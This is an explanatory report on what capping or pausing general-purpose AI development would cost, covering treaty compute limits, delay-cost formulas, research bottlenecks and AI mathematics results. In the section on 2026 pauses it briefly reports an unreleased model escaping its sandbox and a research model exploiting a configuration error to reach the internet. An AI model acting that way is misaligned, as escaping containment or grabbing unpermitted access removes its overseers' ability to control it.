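# What restricting general-purpose AI would cost, and whether other routes could recover the benefits

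## What would a ceiling on AI capability stop, and what would it leave?

Proposals to stop or slow AI development go back at least to 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The reasons are mostly about safety. More capable systems could help attackers build weapons or break into computer networks, and some researchers expect that sufficiently capable systems would act against human interests in ways nobody could correct. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a possible treaty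 for such a ban.

A ceiling on AI capability would sacrifice some benefits, because the abilities that worry its supporters are often the ones that could find drugs or take over tedious paperwork. How much would be lost depends first on what the ceiling stops, and proposals called "a pause" differ enormously on that.

Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that handle many kinds of task. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can each draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Specialised AI (also called narrow AI or tool AI) does one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or steering a car. A capability ceiling is a rule that stops developers from making AI systems more capable than a set level, whatever measure of capability the rule uses.

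Scher and colleagues would rather limit systems by what they can do, but no one can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for. Both groups therefore use training compute as the measure instead. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

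Inference, which means running a model after it has been trained, needs far less hardware at any one time than training does. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Governments would find training much easier to police than inference, so the compute-based proposals mostly restrict training and leave inference alone. This greatly reduces the benefits lost, because hospitals and law firms could keep using today's models for whatever those models can already do.

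A fixed FLOP limit would still let capability rise, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. In the estimates that Barnett collects, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) two years from now would match a run of about 9 × 10^24 today, and at the high end, one of 3.6 × 10^27. To prevent that rise, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that produces the efficiency gains. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly to revise the limit. Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research too.

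Restrictions also differ in how they affect the timing of progress. A short pause stops work for days or months, after which it resumes where it left off. A slower pace delays each generation of models without stopping work. A fixed ceiling lets developers reach a set level of capability but go no further. A halt of unknown length stops progress now and ends when some condition is met, such as researchers showing that they can make much more capable systems safe, which might take five years or fifty.

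### The terms of the Scher agreement

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think a halt of unknown length is the only acceptable response to the risk. Their draft agreement starts with the United States and China, each with a veto, and then adds as many other states as possible. It sets three limits on training compute, which the table lists alongside some existing models.

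| Training compute (FLOP) | What sits there |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Anyone may train below this without permission; inspectors must approve and may monitor anything above it |
| 10^23 | The largest further training run allowed on a model that predates the agreement |
| 10^24 | New training above this is banned |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general-purpose model |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, its successor for step-by-step reasoning |
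| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the frontier to leave a safety margin, because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

We can only roughly guess how far the ceiling is below the frontier in December 2026, because the leading laboratories mostly do not publish the training compute of their newest models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that frontier training compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year. If that rate held, a laboratory that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025 would now be using 3 or 4 × 10^25, thirty or forty times the ceiling. The largest closed models probably started from a higher base.

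A ceiling at 10^24 would therefore require any new model to be much smaller than the ones already on sale. For some years at least, the best general-purpose AI available would probably be the models that existed when the agreement took effect.

People could still run those models. They could also improve how they use them, such as through better prompting, because the draft's list of restricted frontier methods leaves out anything that does not change a model's weights. Data centres could stay in private hands and keep serving customers, but within 120 days every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The threshold is 16 because, under favourable assumptions, that many chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to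 reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do modest training but would find a banned run impractical. Chip factories could also keep producing wherever monitors can track the chips, so the supply of inference might even grow.

Training in the monitored band, between 10^22 and 10^24, would be possible but slow and intrusive. A developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site.

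The research ban is the part of their proposal that Scher and colleagues like least. It would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade verification. They hope the damage outside the field of AI would be negligible, but accept that the ban "must be somewhat broad within AI". They include it because of the drift described above. The transformer, the design underlying current language models, by itself cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of about seven.

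The rules are looser for specialised AI. The technical body could authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other work it judges safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. But either the United States or China could veto an exception, which matters for the largest scientific models. Anything under 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.

Scher and colleagues write that the restrictions would last "potentially decades". The conditions they suggest for lifting them include several years of demonstrated success at alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong protection against misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on it being enough.

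The agreement limits what the world would lose mainly by letting people keep running existing models. That permission rests on the judgment that no model of 2025 was dangerous enough to need policing once trained. Barnett, who also works at the institute, still made that judgment in 2026, but he says that if it fails, inspectors would have to check what even small clusters are running. In the last resort, states might switch their chips off, which would end the economic benefits of inference too. The judgment now looks less secure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic (the company behind Claude), reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Barnett thinks a system that can do AI research by itself would need controls on inference, so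 the same treaty text might preserve fewer of AI's benefits in 2027 than it would have in 2025.

### A higher cap, and a slower pace

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would "close the gates" to those systems and encourage tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. His proposal includes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, and strict legal liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties.

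Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. On the rough figures above, developers growing at the old rate would reach it in at most about two years, and general-purpose models would keep improving until then. But Aguirre also limits inference, which Scher and colleagues do not, so the two ceilings would hurt different users. A company that is content with a 2026 model but wants to run it at enormous speed is more likely to be hurt by Aguirre's.

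Amodei wants to pace AI development rather than impose a ceiling in this sense. By pacing, he means giving companies time to make each generation of models safe while training and technical progress continue. He asks for three things: outside evaluators in each leading company with the same access as an employee, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

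*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. The law's most concrete element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Customers could presumably still use the new model during that period.

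Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has estimated the delay this would cause. The median result in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. He stresses that both numbers are very uncertain, and they come from a model of a process that has not happened yet. Lifland uses them to argue for going further, with a pause as soon as possible and then a deal with China. They can also serve as a first estimate of cost, because any benefits from those systems would be delayed by roughly the same few months.

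### The pauses of 2026

The laboratories have meanwhile paused some of their own work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI halted frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

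Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) described the decision on 3 December in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, when the delay was still under way and Anthropic's current models remained available. The company has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable.

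Critics doubt that the delay will have much effect. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't verify the delay. Anthropic also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November despite the delay. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 or 3 days, because research continues while the training run is on hold, although he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect.

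These episodes are weak evidence of what a ceiling would cost. Customers kept the models they had, and Anthropic's customers also got new ones. Nobody can infer the cost of a twenty-year ceiling from an 11-day interruption.

### Three kinds of cost

The cost of a ceiling is measured against what would have happened without one. The gross cost is the value of everything a ceiling removes if nothing replaces it. Other routes, such as specialised AI or better use of older models, may recover some fraction of that value, called the recovery share, and the net cost is what remains. If the recovery share were 40%, the net cost would be 60% of the gross cost. The harms that a ceiling prevents should be counted separately, because combining the two would hide how much benefit is given up to prevent how much harm.

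Some benefits would only be delayed. Suppose a more capable system would have found a treatment in 2031 and a pause moves the discovery to 2034. Some people who fall ill in 2032 would die before the treatment arrived, while those who fall ill in 2040 would be unaffected. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Nearly all the loss from a slower pace or a short pause comes from delay, and it grows with the length of the wait.

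Other benefits would be lost for good, either because the ceiling never lifts and no other method leads to the same discovery, or because the opportunity expires, as when a species dies out before anyone finds a way to save it. A halt of unknown length carries more of this risk than a pause with a set end date. Scher and colleagues list forgone beneficial capabilities among their proposal's drawbacks.

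Some benefits would remain under a ceiling but be harder to get. People could still get legal advice, tuition or working software from a professional, or from a 2026 model whose output somebody has to check. Either would take more money or time than a better model that could do the whole job, and some people would go without.

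## How is the cost of a delay estimated?

An analyst can estimate the gross and net cost of a ceiling by comparing three futures: one without the ceiling, one with it, and one with it in which other routes help. In a hypothetical example, a disease kills 1 million people a year, and an undiscovered treatment would prevent half of those deaths. Without a ceiling, AI helps researchers bring the treatment to patients in year 12. With a ceiling, the treatment arrives in year 20 without other routes and in year 15 with them.

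Each extra year of waiting leads to 500,000 deaths, so extending the wait from 12 to 20 years has a gross cost of 4 million deaths. With other routes, patients wait three extra years instead of eight, and the net cost is 1.5 million deaths. The other routes therefore prevent 2.5 million of the 4 million deaths, a recovery share of 62.5%.

That share applies only to a delay of eight years. The other routes deliver the treatment in year 15 however long the ceiling lasts, so if a pause moved it from year 12 to year 13, the full 500,000 lives would be lost and the other routes would recover none of them. The net loss grows with the delay for three years and then stops growing. The other routes can therefore recover a smaller share of the loss from a short pause than from a long ceiling, even though the short pause causes a smaller total loss.

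### The formula

Real treatments reach patients gradually, as doctors learn about them and health systems agree to pay. Let B(t) be the benefit in year t without a ceiling, measured here in deaths prevented per year. If a ceiling postpones everything by d years, the benefit in year t is B(t − d), and the loss is the total difference:

Loss = ∫ [B(t) − B(t − d)] dt = d × (yearly benefit at full uptake)

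The integral simplifies because the two curves have the same shape, with one shifted d years to the right. They are d years apart at every height, so the area between them is d times their final height. The speed of uptake does not affect the total, provided it is the same in both cases and the analyst counts until both curves level off. If uptake in the example took ten years, the ceiling would still lead to 4 million deaths, but the last of them would come around year 30.

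In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same geometry to human progress as a whole. He calculates that advancing all progress by a short time gains roughly that time multiplied by the difference between how good the world is at humanity's end and how good it is now. A delay of the same length loses the same amount. This holds if humanity ends at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out. If progress itself causes the end, for instance through a dangerous technology, then faster progress only brings the end sooner, and a delay is a gain.

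Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence accept that delaying it could cost lives. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that delay would cost lives if superintelligence didn't kill "exactly the same people". An estimate of the cost of delay leaves out the risk that superintelligence would kill people, because the harms that delay avoids are counted separately.

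The same page calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, and analysts can make the same mistake by counting a delay as a permanent loss. If the treatment for the invented disease never arrived, 44 million lives would be lost by year 100, eleven times as many as with the eight-year delay. A reader commenting on the blog Planned Obsolescence supposes that AI able to do scientists' work arrives in 2035 and brings a cure for cancer in 2040 instead of 2200. A ten-year ceiling would then delay the cure to 2050, which would add ten years of cancer deaths but keep the other 150 years of benefit.

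The formula also depends on what full uptake means. In *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, Stewart, Stewart and colleagues (2018) did this calculation for 27 uses of cancer drugs. They multiplied the extra survival in each trial by the number of people who die each year of the cancer being treated. Nivolumab, for one type of lung cancer, added 0.27 years for each of about 397,000 patients worldwide, so about 107,000 life-years were lost for each year of delay. The median across the examples was 79,920.

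Those figures assume that every eligible patient gets the drug. In Ontario, only 24% of patients with the most common form of lung cancer that had spread received the approved, government-funded drugs. Stewart and colleagues estimate that cutting the time from discovery to approval to five years would have saved over 19 million life-years across all their examples if every patient were treated. If only a tenth were treated, the estimate falls to about 1.9 million. Slow uptake can also add to a delay. In *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs* (2020), Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues studied 12 cancer drugs that were approved on average 242 days later in Europe than in the United States. They counted the slow spread after approval as part of the loss.

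### Progress that would have come anyway

In the example, AI deserves credit only for making the treatment available eight years earlier, because researchers find it by year 20 even under the ceiling. Ord calls progress of this kind overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought it forward rather than making it possible.

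Deaths may also fall before the treatment arrives. Adjusted for ageing populations, the rate at which people lose years of life to early death fell by 18.7% between 2010 and 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, a Global Burden of Disease Study report. That is about 1.6% a year. If deaths from the invented disease fell at the same pace, the gross cost would be 3.1 million lives instead of 4 million.

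AI might also fail to help. If there is only a 40% chance that unrestricted AI would bring the treatment forward, and otherwise it arrives in year 20 with or without a ceiling, the expected gross cost is 40% of 4 million deaths, or 1.6 million. Stewart and colleagues could skip this step because they picked drugs that had already worked in trials. Anyone estimating the cost of a future ceiling has to include this probability, which is usually a guess.

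### Lives, healthy years and money

Counting deaths gives equal weight to a drug that adds four months of life and a vaccine that adds seventy years. Epidemiologists therefore often count years of life lost instead. In *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues (2025) multiply the deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy at that age. By this measure, the world lost 1.81 billion years of life in 2023, or about 29 years per death.

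Even this misses a lot of suffering. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* adds 990 million years for time lived with illness or disability, over a third of the total burden. The largest causes of this illness and disability were low back pain, depression and anxiety. A cure for back pain would prevent few deaths, so an estimate that counts only lives would give it almost no value.

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) account for both how long people live and how healthy they are. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts for less. If each person saved from the invented disease lived another 12 years at a quality of 0.75, each prevented death would be worth 9 QALYs. The gross cost would be 36 million QALYs and the net cost 13.5 million.

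Many analysts also discount the future, so that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, the example's gross cost falls from 4 million deaths to about 2.5 million, and its net cost from 1.5 million to about 1.0 million. The recovery share falls slightly, to 60%, because the years that other routes save are the later ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses 3% as its medium rate and 1.5% as its low rate in models that weigh the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe. At 1.5%, the example's gross cost would be about 3.1 million deaths and its net cost about 1.2 million.

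It makes sense to discount money because people will probably be richer later and get less from each extra dollar, and because money saved today can earn interest. Ord argues that neither reason applies to lives or wellbeing. People may prefer their own treats sooner, but he cites experiments in which they were roughly indifferent about when other people receive a benefit. He would account for the chance that the future never arrives with an explicit probability instead of including it in the discount rate. These are strong arguments for showing the undiscounted number of deaths even when an estimate also uses a discount rate.

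Converting lives into money makes it easy to count a gain twice. A treatment that keeps people alive also keeps many of them working, which raises GDP. If an analyst puts a money value on each life, that value reflects much of what the person would have earned and enjoyed, so adding the rise in GDP counts those earnings again. It is safer to count health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and use money only for gains that don't come through health, such as cheaper software.

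### From a restriction to years of delay

The example of the invented disease gave the dates. A real ceiling limits FLOP or chips, so an analyst first has to estimate how many years that would delay AI progress, and then how the delay would affect treatments.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer a simple rule that halving compute growth also halves capability growth. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long human professionals take, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially.

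Their model makes the time horizon depend on training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find more efficient algorithms by running experiments, which use compute of their own (E). Once the model settles down,

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + k × growth of E)

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and k measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for k. With these values, freezing training compute while experiments kept growing would cut progress roughly in half. Freezing both would make progress keep slowing.

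Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers consider these results consistent with their theory but not decisive.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. When the rule is applied to those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. Benefits that need very reliable AI would therefore probably be delayed the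 most.

The slowdown in that forecast comes from spending, whereas a legal cap could stop compute growth. The model also assumes that compute is the bottleneck in AI research, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more chips. Amodei's report that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors makes this assumption less secure than it was in 2025. If the assumption is wrong, limits on compute would delay progress by less than the rule implies.

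A cap could also slow the search for better algorithms, depending on how much compute that search needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for each published paper. The transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations took almost none, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the 36, as would a limit of eight H100s.

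Half of the innovations might account for much more or less than half of the progress, because Barnett did not measure how much each one helped. He also left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so a cap might have blocked more than he found. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully. The compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 (excluding those that need almost no compute) would take 10^24 FLOP in total, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a single new training run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a different rule, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Under that rule, cutting research compute by three quarters would halve the pace.

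The number of years depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose the ceiling is 35 times below the frontier, roughly where the Scher limit would sit in December 2026, and finding a treatment needs 1,000 times the frontier's effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Suppose also that training compute grows fourfold a year without a ceiling, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. That efficiency rate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), where a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. Unrestricted developers would reach the target in just under three years. Developers under the ceiling would have only the efficiency gains and would take nine and a half years, a delay of nearly seven years.

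If efficiency instead improved sixtyfold a year, the top of the range in *The Closing Window*, the delay would be about 16 months. A successful ban on AI research would lengthen the delay at either rate. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Both calculations assume that efficiency gains help small training runs as much as large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability from the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Developers under a compute ceiling would have to rely on the rise in capability. The study had too little data to show whether algorithmic progress depends on scale, so the delay could easily be longer than these calculations suggest.

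A delay to AI also doesn't necessarily delay a treatment by the same amount. Human researchers keep working and might find the treatment before AI does, and clinical trials take years whether or not AI found the drug. In the example, even a permanent ceiling would postpone the treatment by only eight years.

### Does each day of delay cost 170,000 lives?

People who oppose a pause often skip all these steps and say that 170,000 people die for each day of delay, or about 62 million a year. The figure is accurate as a count of deaths: Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) gives United Nations figures of 62.39 million deaths in 2024, or 170,463 a day. Bostrom uses 170,000 for the daily deaths that continue without superintelligence. Planned Obsolescence uses 150,000 and says nearly all of these deaths are "in some sense" preventable with sufficiently advanced medicine, but still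 argues for slowing down.

The figure of 170,000 is an upper bound on the number of deaths that a one-day delay in AI would cause. The number would be that high only if AI could immediately prevent every death everywhere, and if nothing else could have prevented any of them. Bostrom himself thinks that AI systems just short of human-level generality would be unlikely to reduce deaths much in the short term, because new treatments need trials and then time to reach the whole world.

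If deaths instead fell steadily to zero over thirty years, the formula implies that a one-day delay would still lead to 170,000 additional deaths in total, but at about 5,700 a year. That total requires medicine to eventually prevent every death, which even Bostrom's optimistic scenario doesn't assume. In his scenario, rejuvenation medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. In a world of 8 billion people, nearly 6 million would still die each year.

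The total falls quickly under less extreme assumptions. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, caused 74% of deaths in 2023, according to World Health Organization estimates in *Public health round-up*. The table starts with all deaths and narrows the count step by step. Its last two assumptions are the same as those used for the invented disease.

| Assumption added at each step | Deaths per year of delay | Deaths per day of delay |
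|---|---|---|
| AI makes every death preventable | 62 million | 170,000 |
| It affects only noncommunicable diseases | 46 million | 126,000 |
| Treatments prevent half of those deaths | 23 million | 63,000 |
| There is a 40% chance that AI brings the treatments forward | 9 million | 25,000 |

The last row is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that a delay could still do terrible harm even after large corrections. The starting figure could also change. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect yearly deaths to keep rising as populations age, and the United Nations projects about 123 million in 2100. A delay to treatments that would have arrived in the 2050s could therefore lead to more deaths per year than the same delay today.

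## How much faster would science advance with more capable AI?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei makes one of the largest claims about the benefits a ceiling might prevent. His educated guess is that "powerful AI" could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei has a commercial interest in such systems.

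Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since such discoveries often don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold.

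CRISPR is a good example of an advance held up by the lack of an idea rather than the lack of an experiment. But Amodei's list contains only techniques that worked, not the clever ideas that failed after years in the laboratory, so it probably overstates how often more thinking would have been enough.

Amodei also describes what would limit powerful AI. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead, even for a very intelligent forecaster. Laws, such as the rules on clinical trials, and people's habits also slow progress. The laws of physics can't be broken at all. Amodei expects AI to find ways past some of these limits eventually, for instance by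 developing tests on cells that replace tests on animals, but these limits make him very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws will get in the way more than Amodei expects. In effect, they disagree about how much of the work AI would fail to speed up.

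### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the time that a research project takes, by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

Speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The parts of a research project that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. A ten-year project might consist of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 years, which is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even with instant thinking, it would take five years.

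| Share of time that AI speeds up (s) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amodei's claim amounts to a tenfold speed-up, which requires s to be at least 0.9 however large k is. If AI works only ten times as fast as people, it has to speed up every step to reach tenfold. Most of the speed-up comes from the last few tasks. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising s from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the speed-up from 2 to 3.3, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts it from 17 to 50. A ceiling that stopped AI just short of those last tasks could therefore prevent most of the speed-up.

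The formula describes one project from start to finish. A field can also run more projects at once, as Amodei expects. With ten times the laboratories, staff and money, researchers could have ten results after 5.5 years, but the first would still take 5.5 years. AI could also shorten the slow part by choosing better experiments. If researchers needed only half as many, the example project would take three years, a gain of 3.3 times.

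Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds a third quantity to s and k, which is how strong the bottlenecks are. The formula above assumes they are as strong as possible, because the project needs a fixed amount of every step. Real researchers can sometimes do more of a fast step to save on a slow one, such as running thousands of simulations to decide which ten compounds to test. Economists measure how easily people can make such swaps with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when no swap is possible. If researchers divide their effort in the best way and σ is below 1,

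Speed-up = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0, this is the same formula as before. With σ = 0.5, the example project speeds up 2.3 times instead of 1.8, and infinitely fast thinking speeds it up four times instead of two. A tenfold speed-up from infinitely fast thinking then requires an s of only about 0.68. The claim that bottlenecks rule out a tenfold speed-up therefore depends on an assumption about σ as well as s.

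### Weak links in economic growth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who was not a co-author of Benjamin Jones's paper, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy and calls the slow tasks "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and can be done by either people or machines. Even if machines did all but one of the tasks infinitely well, total output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task.

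Their historical calculation comes close to describing a capability ceiling. They find that if machines in the United States had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Likewise, under a ceiling, existing AI models might become much cheaper to run without taking on new kinds of work.

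The figure is a reason to expect a large loss over decades, but a poor estimate of its size. The calculation freezes every kind of machine, whereas an AI ceiling would still let people invent better tractors and microscopes. Jones and Tonetti also asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, a method they call a "heroic measurement", and they warn that their numbers may change.

When the model is run forward, with automation also speeding up the production of new ideas, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives an example from research: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which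 hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the same essay.

Critics mostly accept the mechanism but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but forecasts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so it is hard to imagine full automation without explosive growth.

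The loss from a ceiling depends heavily on when the large gains from AI would arrive. If Jones is right, a pause of a few years would barely affect growth in the 2030s, and most of the loss would come decades later, when the large gains arrived late. If the critics are right, a ten-year ceiling starting now could mean losing enormous gains within that decade.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, so s should be closer to 1 in mathematics than almost anywhere else. Also, if a model writes its proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, software can verify every step.

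Progress in 2026 was very fast. In February, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. At least five of its proofs were probably correct, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

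In August, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, produced ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems himself, said in Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

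A list of successes doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI had also tried other major problems and failed, but it did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed a set of problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no human help.

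GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, at an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, and the four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, including an Erdős conjecture from 1931 that it disproved. The extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, and 172 of them, on 56 other conjectures, produced no solutions. The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

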